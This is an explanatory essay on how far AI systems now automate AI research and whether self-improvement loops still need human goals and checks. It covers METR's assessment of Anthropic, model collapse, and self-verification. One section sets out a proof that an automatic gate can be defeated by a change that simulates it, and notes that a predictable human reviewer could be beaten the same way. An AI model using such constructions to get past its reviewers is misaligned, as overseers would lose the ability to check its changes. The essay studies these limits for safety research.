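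Another comparison comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the person's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51 percent of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time.

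Anthropic selected these moments because the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64 percent win rate doesn't show that Claude generally has better judgement than its researchers. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If those rates held everywhere, Claude would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. The results are stronger evidence that newer models choose better than older ones, since all the models were tested on the same moments.

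### Who set up the 97 percent experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of a gap that the strong model recovers under weak supervision. The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the weak supervisor scored 60 percent and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80, a strong model that reached 70 percent under weak supervision would have recovered half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the actual gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

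People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. Anthropic says people's only meaningful role was setting the direction. This suggests people also supplied the starting directions, but Anthropic doesn't describe them in the article or say whether each agent received a different one. Those details would be useful because a one-sentence hint helped AlphaEvolve a lot.

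The comparison with the two researchers is also uneven. Two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total, and the article doesn't include how much computing the researchers used.

The metric depended on correct answers, which are needed to measure the ceiling. Researchers study weak supervision because someday nobody may have those answers, so the agents could test their ideas against a score that wouldn't exist in real use. Anthropic says that the result didn't transfer cleanly to its production-scale models. The experiment shows that agents can do a great deal of research once someone has chosen a numerical measure of success, but choosing the right measure for this question may be the harder part of the work.

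### What "research intern" and "leads" mean

In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition includes human direction, reaching the goal doesn't mean that people have stopped choosing the research questions. OpenAI's next goal, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

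OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of what the agent achieves.

Later that month, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the figure is part of a set of measures the company will publish regularly. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) puts the verb in quotation marks, and the claim depends heavily on what "leads" means. Leading must require more than writing the code, since Claude was already writing over 80 percent of that in May. But if people pick 100 projects and Claude leads 26 of them, people have still chosen the direction of all 100. The percentage also depends on whether the company counts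 projects, tasks or hours, and it doesn't show whether the work Claude leads matters more or less to the next model than the rest.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking the capital share of research spending, meaning the fraction spent on things like computing instead of people. That share could rise just because a company bought more chips, so it would need to be used with other measures.

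### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, of METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, worked out what Anthropic's eightfold figure would imply about research. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and writing. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and changes nothing else, total output rises by a factor of

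M^β

where β is the share of time that the researcher spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = ½, output rises 2.83 times. Kwa keeps β at one half throughout but is unsure of it. If coding took only a third of the time, the same formula gives exactly 2.

The simplest version assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa found that output rises by nearly the same amount when this assumption is relaxed, because researchers would move their time to wherever it helped most. If code can do little to replace other work, researchers would code less, so an eightfold rise in code means that AI has made coding perhaps 23 times faster per hour, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code replaces other work easily, researchers would spend most of their time coding, and a speedup of about five times would be enough to produce the same eightfold rise.

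Assumptions about the code itself matter more:

| Assumption about the code | Rise in a researcher's output |
|---|---|
| Each line is worth as much as before | 2.75 to 2.91 times |
| AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than routine code | 2.33 to 2.66 times |
| The same, and AI writes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job | 1.84 to 2.08 times |

The 1.83 comes from only ten developers in an early-2025 experiment, and Kwa calls it sketchy. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought a doubling plausible but objected to concluding so much from one metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, researchers are producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's formula then gives a rise of 1.6 times.

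A company's research speeds up less than its researchers' output does, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45. With no extra computing, the eightfold rise in code can therefore mean that each researcher gets 2.83 times as much done and research as a whole moves 1.77 times as fast. Both figures would be lower if much of the code is padding.

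Surveys of researchers don't settle how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) reported a median speedup of 3 times, but said the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Even estimates of speed can be badly wrong. Open-source developers in the early-2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

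### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

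METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that new models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

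Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but that the unreleased models make this explanation hard to maintain.

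METR guesses that AI assistance caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80 percent is a judgement by people who saw a lot of evidence, and METR did not measure it by comparing teams with and without AI.

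Readers can check only part of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely and list what was missing. It also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw all of it might still disagree with the estimate.

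The redactions leave more doubt about the cause of the doubling than about the doubling itself, because Anthropic's own estimate was also close to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The difference between the versions matters because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

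### Why 80 percent of the acceleration is not 80 percent of the progress

Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two. The acceleration is the extra unit. If AI assistance accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, AI added 0.8 units, which is 40 percent of the year's progress. Without AI, the company would have made 1.2 units.

The greater the acceleration, the larger the share of all progress that 80 percent of the extra represents. At 1.3 times the old pace, it is 0.24 of 1.3 units, or 18 percent. At three times the old pace, it is 1.6 of 3 units, or 53 percent.

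The 40 percent leaves out some of AI's contribution, because Anthropic's engineers already used AI during the earlier period and some of the first unit depended on it. The remaining 60 percent is not the human share. Progress would presumably have stopped without people, so a test that measures a contribution by removing it would credit them with nearly all of the progress. Shares measured this way need not add up to 100 percent.

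### Whether the remaining human steps limit the rest

If people still perform some steps at the old speed, those steps may come to determine the speed of the whole process. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If the steps that stay at their old speed took a share h of the original time, the whole process can speed up by at most 1/h, however fast the rest becomes. The limit is 2 times if people's steps originally took half the time, and 20 times if they took 5 percent.

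There are signs of such a limit. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its employees now have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Similarly, someone who replied to Kwa's note said that in product development, AI lets people test more ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before.

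Kwa argues that the eightfold figure rules out the strictest version of this view. If half of the old work was not coding, and code were useless without a matching amount of that other work, nobody would have a reason to write more than twice as much code. But this argument assumes that people write code only when it helps the research. Kwa lists tools that METR staff generated and would never have written by hand, including a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks. If much of the extra code at Anthropic is like that, a strict limit could still exist.

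Anthropic says that setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work, and that most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On those assumptions, Amdahl's law puts the maximum speed at no less than 11 times the old pace. But Amdahl's law is only about time, and choosing a problem may take an afternoon yet determine whether a year of experiments is worth anything. The 97 percent result that failed to transfer suggests that faster experiments don't make up for a badly chosen goal.

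METR looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

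## Whether the human inputs are temporary or necessary

People still set goals, check results and approve releases at the companies that use AI to build AI. Whether they will always have to can be divided into three questions. Must people keep doing a given task, such as writing test problems? Must the self-improvement loop get information from outside itself? Must someone choose what counts as better?

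AlphaProof shows that the answer can differ from one human input to another. Lean, a proof checker, has removed the need for mathematicians to mark its practice proofs. The marks must still come from outside the model, because its confidence in a proof doesn't make the proof valid. People also had to decide that proving theorems was worth doing, since Lean can't determine that.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

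The best historical evidence that human inputs are temporary comes from the board game Go. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol after learning partly from human experts' games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves, learned only by playing against itself, and beat the 2016 version 100 games to 0. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes AlphaGo Zero as using no human data or guidance, and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules.

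DeepMind also tested, in effect, whether self-play could replace experts' games. It trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. This network predicted them better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Experts' games had been the most obvious human input to AlphaGo, and the program played better without them.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used one algorithm, AlphaZero, with nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and trained a separate network for each game. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses.

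| What people supplied | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' games | Yes | No | No |
| Hand-designed features of a position | Yes | No | No |
| Use of the Go board's symmetries | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rules, including who wins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The network's design and the learning rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

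In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus objected to DeepMind's claim that these systems began as blank slates. People had built in the search, the rules, the handling of symmetries and the convolutional layers, which let a network recognise a pattern anywhere on the board. Most of the team knew Go well. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had much less built in, and Marcus suspected it would have failed at Go.

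DeepMind's own measurements support Marcus. DeepMind had removed human knowledge of how to play Go from AlphaGo Zero, but the program still relied on human knowledge of how to build Go programs, including the search. With its search, the final AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. Without the search, the same network's rating was 3,055. A gap of 200 points means winning three games out of four. The search contributed even more than the difference in ratings suggests, because the network had learned by imitating the moves that the search selected.

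The best reply to Marcus is that the list of built-in parts keeps getting shorter. AlphaZero ignored the symmetries even in Go, and still won by 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. DeepMind's later MuZero learned its own model of the rules and used it to look ahead. But each of these programs still needed someone to provide a game and a definition of winning. The learning also doesn't carry over from one game to another. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

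### Learning from experience instead of from people

David Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, extended the argument beyond games in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect agents to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, over long periods, because imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. Rewards would come from measurements such as heart rate or exam results. They object to rewards based on a person's opinion of an action before its effects are known, since a system trained that way can't discover good ideas that the person doesn't appreciate. A person's report of how a cake tasted, however, gives the system real evidence of an effect.

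Silver and Sutton argue for doing without human examples and predictions, but their proposal still needs human goals. A user states an aim, such as getting fitter, and the system learns which measurements to reward. It adjusts the rewards when the user is dissatisfied.

People may not need to write the learning rule either. Researchers have traditionally designed this formula, which determines how an agent changes after each experience, by hand. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind had a neural network produce the rule, and adjusted that network so that the agents using it earned more reward. The rule, DiscoRL, outperformed all existing rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games and also did well on games not used in the search. DeepMind still supplied the games, their scores, the agents' design and the method for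 finding the rule. A version discovered on 103 games and simulated worlds generally did better on unfamiliar tests than the one discovered on the 57 Atari games, so people's choice of environments still mattered.

Yang's dissertation gives a reason to expect more results like this: AI can search through more versions of a learning algorithm than people could try by hand. Yang also had a model generate extra training text from a fixed stock of human text. If that works at scale, human text will still be an input, but people will not have to keep producing more. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that researchers in China have set out five levels of progress towards "the last AI built by humans".

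### Why copying itself can't improve a model

Suppose a model writes text and its successor trains to imitate that text. If Q is the distribution of what the model writes and R is the distribution of what the successor writes, the average training loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

When a model with output distribution Q trains a successor, with distribution R, only to imitate it, the loss is the entropy H(Q), which is fixed, plus D, which measures how far R departs from Q. The loss is therefore lowest when R equals Q. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) conclude in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that pure self-imitation gives a model no direction in which to improve, because the ideal successor is an exact copy.

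Finite sampling makes the loss of diversity worse. In the simplest version of their model, each generation consists of N samples from the one before, and a measure of diversity is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N per generation. With N = 1,000, half the diversity is gone after about 700 generations. Eventually only one distinct output remains, and which one is random. This is an extreme form of model collapse, the damage that can build up when models train repeatedly on model output.

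A small amount of outside data can keep the loop from degenerating. If a share α of each generation's training data comes from an accurate outside source, that round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If the share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the 99th round uses 1 percent outside data and leaves 1 percent of the original error, which keeps shrinking towards zero. If the share instead falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error never goes away. These calculations ignore sampling noise, which the loop can control by drawing enough samples. The outside share can therefore shrink towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier, stronger claim that a loop degenerates whenever the outside share vanishes, but Zenil and colleagues now correct it.

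These results rule out unlimited improvement by imitation alone, but they don't apply once something independent selects what the successor learns. A Go program generates all its own games, for example, but the rules still determine who won. The outside signal doesn't have to come from a person, and Zenil and colleagues give sensor readings, failed experiments and proof checkers as examples. They add that even a large body of human text may provide no correction if the model has already learned what is in it.

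The outside input the loop needs also depends on the subject. A proof checker adds no facts about the world, but it lets a system establish more of what its axioms already imply. Computing cannot extract more information about a new drug's side effects than the existing data contain, according to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Learning more requires a trial, run by a person or a machine.

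### When a model judges its own work

A model can also try to correct itself by judging its answers and training on those it approves. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the potential gain the generation-verification gap. In the simplest case, this gap is the accuracy of the approved answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

A model's approved answers will be more accurate than its answers overall as long as it approves right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. This is a weaker requirement than the one people often state, that "judging must be easier than generating". For example, a model might answer correctly 90 percent of the time, and approve 80 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Its verdicts would be correct only 78 percent of the time, so it would judge less accurately than it answers, but about 95 percent of the answers it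 approved would be right, compared with 90 percent of all its answers.

If the successor learns the approved answers faithfully, it improves by roughly the size of the gap, so it gains nothing from this step when there is no gap. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, regardless of the model's capacity, and the answers became less varied. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may take more rounds to reach zero. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) also describes progress as approaching a ceiling, which a small amount of outside data might raise by improving the model's judgement.

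An outside judge can limit how far a model improves. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a model that repeatedly trains on its own outputs, keeping only those that a fixed verifier accepts. For linear regression, where a model is a set of estimated numbers, they proved that the model's estimates converge to the verifier's. If the true value is 2 and the verifier's estimate is 2.1, a model that starts at 1.5 will approach 2, pass it and settle at 2.1.

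Their experiment with a small image generator shows how much such a verifier can still contribute. The generator began with 500 images of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of filtered training, its digits looked comparable to those of a generator trained on 60,000 images, but without the filter they degenerated.

The theorem rules out lasting improvement beyond a fixed, biased verifier in that setting. Lasting improvement may still be possible with a verifier that is exact or that improves along with the model. The verifier can be a person or a better model.

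### What an automatic gate can't guarantee

A loop that rewrites its own code also needs a gate to determine which changes to keep. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no program that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs a change that contains a copy of the gate and uses the copy to compute the gate's verdict on the change. The change then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Hiding the gate makes such a change harder to find, but the change still exists.

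The theorem rules out only a gate that judges every change correctly when a change can be any program, with no limit on its running time. A gate can still reject every bad change if it also rejects some good ones. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would change its code only after proving that the change helps, so it would miss infinitely many improvements.

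With a time limit and a fixed number of proposals, a gate can test every proposal. It can then guarantee a better test score, but not a better system. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks but takes too long on each, so it scores 0 under the time limit. Each change makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve another, even with more time. After five changes, its score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss. Autoresearch faces a similar risk because its training runs last only five minutes.

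Moser and colleagues point out that their theorems don't cover gates that consult a person, because a person isn't a program that is certain to finish. This exclusion isn't evidence that people do better. Human reviewers also have limited time, and if a program could predict a reviewer's verdicts, someone could construct the same kind of change to defeat the reviewer.

### Where a goal could come from

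None of these theorems provides a goal, and neither do test results or proof checkers. A goal has to come from somewhere, but a person doesn't have to supply it each time. A system could draw on aims it picked up in training. In one of Infinity Machine's unattended runs, an agent did this on a small scale when it chose which open problem to work on. The aims would still come from people, as the starting model's knowledge does, but no person would be choosing any longer. A loop could evidently run this way, but it might get better at something nobody wants. That risk is the main argument for keeping people in this role, more than any doubt about whether a machine could choose.

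Chen and colleagues divide the work of setting a research direction into two parts. The first is judging a proposed direction, which researchers can test. They cite a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals on which twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic, though better training might fix this. The second is deciding which questions to consider at all, and noticing when a question is no longer worth asking. Better verifiers don't help with this, because a verifier only checks work on a question that has already been chosen. A self-improvement loop can therefore be accurate, honest and stable while pursuing an outdated objective.

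People also get stuck on outdated questions, but other people with different interests can tell them so, which gives them some protection. Several independent AI systems might provide the same protection.

### Who validates improvements in 1,250 papers

In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues classify self-improving systems partly by who validates an improvement:

| Category | Who validates |
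|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person reviews each change |
| Human on the loop | An automatic signal selects changes, while people audit the outcome and control deployment |
| Closed loop | The system validates and applies its own changes without human review |

Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall into the middle category. The survey concludes that people are the field's "verification layer of last resort" and will probably remain important for some time.

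This is a fair description of what researchers build, but it can't show that people are necessary, because a paper belongs in the middle category whether the human audit caught ten serious errors or none. The sample also comes from one preprint server, so it includes work done inside AI companies only where the companies chose to publish it.

In one experiment in the survey, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent. A single verification step in the third round restarted their progress. This is good evidence that a loop needs an outside check, but a person doesn't have to do the checking.

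The strongest counterexample to the claim that human input is necessary is Amazon's A-Evolve-Training, which stopped using its internal score as a guide when that score drifted away from the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues call this the first sign from real use that a self-improvement loop can stop following its own faulty measure. But people supplied the rule to watch for such a gap.

### Salvaggio's question about the "self"

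Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" refers to. AI agents are usually many copies of one trained model. Salvaggio argues that if they learn only from one another, the result resembles a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, with echoes that build into noise. Improvement needs varied input, and something has to be able to change the signal the loop follows. Recent gains in mathematics and coding came from tasks with checkable answers, so they don't show that models are improving at the other work a self-improving system would need to do.

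Salvaggio's main evidence is a study in which models worked on research questions from unpublished conference papers, and the human researchers graded the results. The models managed the engineering but didn't abandon approaches that had clearly failed.

The best reply to Salvaggio's question is that the outcome people fear or hope for doesn't require a single self. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, from a "hard" version, in which an AI rebuilds itself while keeping its memories and goals. The question is a problem for the hard version. In the easy version, one model could design an entirely different one and progress would continue.

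The comparison with a microphone also applies only to a loop that receives nothing from outside. An agent that runs experiments receives results it didn't write. In the logged run of autoresearch, the agent proposed a deeper model, which performed worse when tested. The study of research questions describes what models could do in 2026, so it is weak evidence about what later models will need from people.

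Salvaggio's point about variety still holds despite these replies, because copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Credit for the improvement also depends on what counts as the self. If it is only the model, nearly every working loop gets outside help, but if it is the whole company, including staff, the company has always been improving itself.

### Measurements that would separate the views

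For each generation of a system, researchers could divide the human hours spent on it by the improvement on a fixed scale. If a 10-point gain took 1,000 hours in one generation, 500 in the next and 250 in the one after, that would support the view that human inputs are temporary. If the figure levelled off at 200, that would suggest some human work is hard to replace. The count should include contractors, repairs and failed runs, because otherwise an apparent drop may only mean that the work has moved to another company. Hours also don't measure importance, since the hint that helped AlphaEvolve with Nikodym sets probably took a minute to write.

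To measure the loss when human inputs stop, researchers could run copies of the same loop with equal computing power and change only who supplies new problems, repairs and corrections after a set date. The gains below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Supplier after the set date | Gain on new held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| People, as before | 10 points |
| Nobody | 4 points |
| Another AI system that can run experiments and use exact checkers | 9 points |

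In this case the loop needs outside input, since it loses 6 points without it, but a machine can supply almost all of that input. If the other AI system had also produced a gain of only 4 points, the people would be contributing something it could not replace. Researchers should remove one input at a time and run the loop for several generations, because it can reuse old problems for a while before any loss appears.

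One test of whether the human inputs are necessary would be to have the system pick a problem, write the verifier and search for a solution, all without help. Outside experts would then judge whether the problem was worth solving, whether the verifier was sound and whether the result was new. They would also judge problems that people had chosen, without knowing which were which. The results would have to include every attempt. Infinity Machine's three unattended runs are too few.

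Such a test would still depend on human judgement of what is worth solving, so a system with better taste than its judges could get a low score. Checking a system's decisions against later events would partly solve this problem. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring whether a system drops a line of work while its score is still rising, and whether that decision later proves right. They also propose giving systems goals that are deliberately out of date and scoring whether they notice. Researchers could build that benchmark now, according to the survey, but nobody has.
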